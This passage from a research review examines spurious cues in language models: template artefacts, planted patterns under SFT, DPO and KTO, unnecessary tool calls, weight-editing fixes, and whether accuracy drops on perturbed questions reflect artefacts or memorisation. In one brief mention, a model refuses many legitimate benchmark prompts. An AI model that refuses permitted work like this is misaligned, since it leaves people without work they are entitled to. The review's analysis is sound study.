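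Shaib and colleagues then tested existing models on tasks from FlanV2, an instruction-tuning collection that presents each task through a fixed set of templates. On a tweet sentiment task with synonyms substituted, OLMo-2-7B, which was trained on these data, scored 85% with "in-domain" templates and 48% with "cross-domain" ones. On an NLI task, its accuracy fell from 61% to 46%. GPT-4o fell from 69% to 36% on the sentiment task and from 44% to 21% on the NLI task. The researchers call the GPT-4o results speculative because they don't know whether it was trained on FlanV2.

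The comparison is also partly circular. Shaib and colleagues counted a template as in-domain for an example if the model answered its original wording correctly, and as cross-domain if it didn't. A prompt that a model gets wrong will often stay hard after a few synonym swaps, so some drop would appear even if the model didn't rely on sentence structure. They also found that borrowing sentence structures from other tasks can change how often models refuse harmful requests.

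### Which tuning methods resist planted cues

The training method may affect how strongly a model picks up an artefact. Shuieh and colleagues compared three methods in their experiments with planted patterns. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce good answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) also learns from good and bad answers, but doesn't need them in pairs.

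The table shows average accuracy for three Llama models, with the planted pattern in 10% and then 90% of the training data.

| Planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: correct solutions contain certain words | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Maths: correct answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Questions on a passage: correct answers contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
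| Questions on a passage: the answer comes late in the passage | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
| Questions on a passage: the preferred response is "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that preference methods do better on maths and that SFT does better on questions about passages. Most of the scores support this, but the changes in score suggest a different ranking for resistance to artefacts. DPO lost no more than three points on any task, while SFT lost 12 and 36 points on two of the passage tasks.

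DPO's stability may come from lighter training. SFT made three passes through the data with a learning rate of 0.00002, whereas DPO made one pass at 0.000003, so DPO probably changed the models' weights less. Changing the training method alters a model's final weights but not its data, and a fair comparison would match how much each method changes the weights.

### Tools called for the wrong reason

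An agent can follow a spurious cue and still answer correctly. Yang and colleagues' model learned to search the web when it saw an irrelevant formatting instruction, and a tag imitating a web index had a stronger effect. After training on factual questions with this tag, the model searched the web on 40.1% of school-level maths questions that carried the tag and 0.9% of those that didn't. Accuracy was almost the same, at 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it, so scoring only the answers would not have revealed the shortcut. A plain "[REFERENCE]" tag raised the search rate by 20.1 percentage points.

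Their remedy changes the reward and therefore the weights, but leaves the training questions alone. A second language model judges whether each tool call was necessary, and the agent loses half a point for each unnecessary one:

$$r^{\text{total}}=r^{\text{task}}-0.5\times(\text{number of unnecessary calls})$$

A correct answer earns one point, so two unnecessary searches cancel it out. With this reward, the web-index tag no longer increased searches, and accuracy on the tagged school maths questions was 92.8%. The judge counts any web search on a maths problem as unnecessary, so the reward directly penalises the behaviour the test measures. The reward may work less well where the need for a tool is debatable.

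### Associations from pretraining

Cues learned in pretraining are harder to isolate because they often reflect true facts. Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, studied them with PrOntoQA, a test of yes-or-no deductions from stated rules. They compared questions that agree with common sense, questions with swapped terms that contradict it, and questions with made-up words.

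GPT-4o scored 78.3% on the set with made-up words. Its score was about seven points higher (85.0%) when familiar words fitted common sense and about eleven points lower (67.0%) when they contradicted it. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its score on the contradictory set to 80.3%, but adding solved examples lowered it to 73.5%. Whether common-sense knowledge is an artefact depends on the task, as Eisenstein argued about words in reviews. It is useful in most conversations, but the rules of this test make it irrelevant.

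Gui and Ji's remedy uses GPT-4o mini to replace the events in each question with random capital letters, in training and at test time. The table compares this remedy with ordinary fine-tuning for Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model that gave only the final answer.

| Fine-tuning | Fits common sense | Contradicts it | Made-up words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ordinary examples | 99.8% | 61.5% | 71.3% |
| 100 examples with letters | 89.0% | 83.8% | 88.8% |
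| 90% of the data, ordinary | 100.0% | 58.0% | 77.3% |
| 90% of the data, with letters | 99.3% | 91.5% | 95.5% |

More ordinary data did not help on the contradictory questions, because it came from the same common-sense set. The letters helped a great deal, but they lowered scores on common-sense questions. The paper states that this drop was at most three points, which is true only for the larger training set. With 100 examples, the drop was nearly 11 points.

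Replacing the misleading words with letters brought no gain on CLadder, a causal-reasoning test where swapping events had made little difference to GPT-4o's results, when fine-tuning used the larger training set and reasoning steps. Accuracy on CLadder's contradictory questions was 95.7% with ordinary fine-tuning and 94.6% with letters. The method changes the training data, the weights and the test inputs. It removes the misleading words from the input rather than training the model to ignore them, and it depends on another model to find them.

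Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, asked Llama 3.1 8B whether hospital discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases. They changed only the word giving the patient's gender, which was irrelevant to these diagnoses. The answer changed in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, depending on the disease. These results don't show whether the model learned to associate gender with these diseases from medical text, general web text or later tuning.

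The correction adjusts the model's output without changing its weights or training data. It compares the answer the model favours at an early layer with the one it favours at the last layer. If both layers favour the same answer and the preference has grown clearly stronger, the method pushes the output towards that answer. If both favour "yes" but the preference has hardly grown, it pushes the output towards "no". If the two layers favour different answers, it leaves the output unchanged.

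This corrected 17.7% of the model's errors and made 1.3% of its correct answers wrong. For hypertension, the disease most affected, the share of answers that changed with gender fell from 53.5% to 38.0%, which is still high. The reduction is useful because the method can be used without knowing the cue, unlike Matton and colleagues' averaging over edited inputs.

### Removing part of a fine-tuning update

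Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, edit the weights after fine-tuning has finished. For each weight matrix, they subtract the original values from the fine-tuned ones and split the difference into simple components, ordered by size. This is a singular value decomposition:

$$\Delta W=W_{\text{fine-tuned}}-W_{\text{base}}=\sum_{i}\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top},\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$$

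They then add back only the *k* largest components:

$$\widetilde W=W_{\text{base}}+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

The idea is that fine-tuning stores broad task patterns in the large components and weaker regularities, including artefacts, in the small ones. The researchers tested this on four datasets, including MultiNLI, QQP and CivilComments, using three models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They measured the gap in accuracy between examples that follow the artefact and examples that contradict it.

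Keeping between 5% and 20% of the components reduced this gap by 23% to 68% and lowered accuracy by less than two points. The abstract describes the best result as a fivefold reduction, but 68% is about threefold. Keeping random components, or only the smallest, worked less well, so the order of the components seems to matter.

The editing needs no new data or group labels. However, the reported results use the setting that most reduced the gap on the evaluation data, and measuring that gap requires group labels. Someone without those labels would have to guess how much to remove.

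Some of the improvement may also come from undoing the fine-tuning. In a control experiment, Sun and Troitskii added a marker to every negative film review and no positive ones. The fine-tuned model scored about 51% on balanced data, and removing components raised its accuracy to about 87% by returning it to the original model. Sun and Troitskii acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the gain on MultiNLI, QQP and FEVER comes from the same effect.

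### Preference data

Developers also use preference data to train reward models, which score the answers of another model during its training. A cue in the preference data could therefore affect many later answers.

*UNMASK* applied its search for executable patterns to RewardBench2, a set of preference data for evaluating reward models. Each of its six parts had different cues:

- **Safety:** apologetic refusals were the strongest cue, with an odds ratio of 161 and a precision of 100%.
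- **Focus:** length and formatting marked the rejected responses, and nine of the ten leading patterns did not depend on particular words.
- **Ties:** length predicted the preference with an odds ratio of 2.0, although the designers meant this part to be neutral.
- **Maths and factuality:** cues included a teacher-like opening in maths and section headings in factuality.
- **Precise instruction-following:** none of the 95 candidate patterns passed the statistical tests.

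Ravuru and Srivastava found these correlations in a dataset but did not test whether any model relies on them. Some of the correlations may be legitimate. Refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request, for example, although apologising is a matter of style. RewardBench2 is a test set, so its cues may inflate the scores of reward models without having influenced their training.

### Why accuracy falls on edited questions

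Tests of recent commercial models mostly measure how much accuracy falls after an edit, and a fall can have several causes.

| Cause | What should happen | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Artefact | Accuracy survives edits that keep the cue, even if they destroy the meaning, and falls when the cue disappears or misleads | Change the cue and the meaning separately |
| Memorised test item | Accuracy depends on whether the model saw that item in training | Write new items in the same style |
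| Difficulty | Accuracy falls because the edited question takes more work or leaves out information | Add the same work to questions without the suspected cue |

Some studies name a cause that their test can't establish. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) uses a competition's rule for maths problems that a model always solves in their original form. Under this rule, the model's answer counts as "spurious" if accuracy drops by at least 25 points under any of seven kinds of rewrite, including typing errors and an added statement that makes the problem unsolvable. A model could fail such tests without having learned any artefact.

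Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, rewrote problems from AIME, a US school mathematics competition, in 13 reversible ways, such as reversing the word order, writing the text in a zigzag across a grid or mixing two problems together. They told the models how to recover the original. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro performed well, while Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the prompts. Among five open models, average accuracy fell by up to 54%.

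The open models most likely failed because the task was harder. They had to decode the text before solving the problem, and answers over the length limit counted as wrong. The researchers also gave models several unaltered problems in one prompt and scored only the last. The open models again did worse than on a single problem, although no edit had removed or reversed a cue.

Typing errors also tend to leave cues intact. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), swapping letters lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on school maths questions from 90% to 70%, even with step-by-step reasoning. The paper attributes such losses to the way the model splits misspelled words into unfamiliar pieces.

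Other edits mislead the solver or withhold information. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (Lyu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) turned 620 science problems into tasks of 3 to 13 steps and introduced false premises, conflicting evidence or bad advice along the way. One kind of edit removes a condition that the solution needs, but responses are still graded against the original answer. Models that did better on the unedited tasks sometimes lost more accuracy on the edited ones. Trusting a user's false statement is a weakness in an assistant, but it is different from relying on a correlation in the training data.

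Results are mixed for simpler rewrites. *aiXamine* (2026) reports consistently high accuracy for most models when it changes the style or individual words, with Gemini 3 scoring highest. *perturber* (2026), a tool for making standard edits, cites a study by Romanou and colleagues that found losses of up to 12%. In that study, a single kind of edit reversed the ranking of two models in 63% of cases. Small losses can therefore matter when developers choose between models with similar scores.

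### Memorised test items or artefacts?

Well-known benchmarks have been on the web for years, so a model may have seen their questions. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested whether Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could reproduce the wrong options in multiple-choice questions. The exact wording of a wrong option is hard to deduce, so reproducing it suggests memorisation. All three models succeeded more often on existing benchmarks than on newly generated questions, though the paper suggests that patterns among the options may also have helped.

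Researchers disagree about how memorisation should affect a model's accuracy on edited questions. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) predicts that accuracy on memorised text will collapse after tiny changes, and shows that GPT-4o fails abruptly on a Shakespeare poem but gradually on a recent news text. Others expect a model to recognise a memorised question despite the changes, which would make it more robust. Researchers therefore can't identify memorisation from the size of a drop in accuracy unless they also compare seen and unseen items.

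Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, made that comparison for NLI. They removed all the nouns from each pair, which often leaves a person unable to judge it, and measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing remained:

$$R=100\cdot\frac{s_{\text{edited}}-c}{s_{\text{original}}-c}$$

Here *s* is accuracy and *c* is the accuracy of guessing. A high *R* is suspicious because the model no longer has the information it should need. OLMo 3 32B scored 89.3% on MultiNLI and had an *R* of 70, so it still labelled about 72% of the pairs correctly without nouns.

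Seven large language models that answered without first reasoning, along with RoBERTa, kept 36% to 72% of their advantage on MultiNLI. On Adversarial NLI, whose writers tried to fool models, they kept only 14% to 29%. A larger version of OLMo 3 resisted this effect no better than a smaller one.

Memorisation does not explain the difference well. OLMo's public training data contained the premises of about 72% of the items checked from the first round of Adversarial NLI, but only 21% of those from MultiNLI. Across 80 comparisons, pairs with premises in the training data were no more robust on average than other pairs. These checks would miss paraphrased copies of the premises.

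The best evidence comes from new pairs with premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two language models wrote some hypotheses in MultiNLI's style and others without its best-known cues, and volunteers checked the labels. The table shows *R* for six of the eight models tested, first with nouns removed from the text and then with only nouns and verbs kept. The second edit removes words such as "not" and "never", which are strong cues in MultiNLI.

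| Model | No nouns: MultiNLI style | No nouns: cue-free | Nouns and verbs only: MultiNLI style | Nouns and verbs only: cue-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50 | 42 | – | – |

All eight models did better on MultiNLI-style pairs than on cue-free pairs when nouns were removed, but all seven models tested with only nouns and verbs did better on the cue-free pairs. The artefact explanation predicts this reversal, and memorised test items can't account for it because the pairs were new. Some of the differences are small given that the sets had only 168 and 148 pairs. The cue-free hypotheses were longer, so the cues may not explain all of the gap.

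The models don't depend entirely on these cues, since they scored 93% to 98% on complete, cue-free pairs. A model can therefore use an artefact when the meaning is missing and still judge the sentences correctly when the meaning is present, so a high *R* is weak evidence of brittleness in normal use.

Grok 4.7, which always reasons before answering, was a partial exception to the pattern. It kept 43% of its advantage on MultiNLI and 38% on Adversarial NLI, a much smaller difference than any other model showed. But the test covered only 400 pairs per task, and Grok followed the usual pattern on the new pairs, so reasoning may not remove the shortcut.

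New test pairs also can't rule out what *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls task contamination, in which a model has seen a benchmark's training examples but not its test items. MultiNLI's training pairs have been public for years. If they were in the pretraining data, the models could have learned the dataset's cues from them, much as BERT did through fine-tuning.
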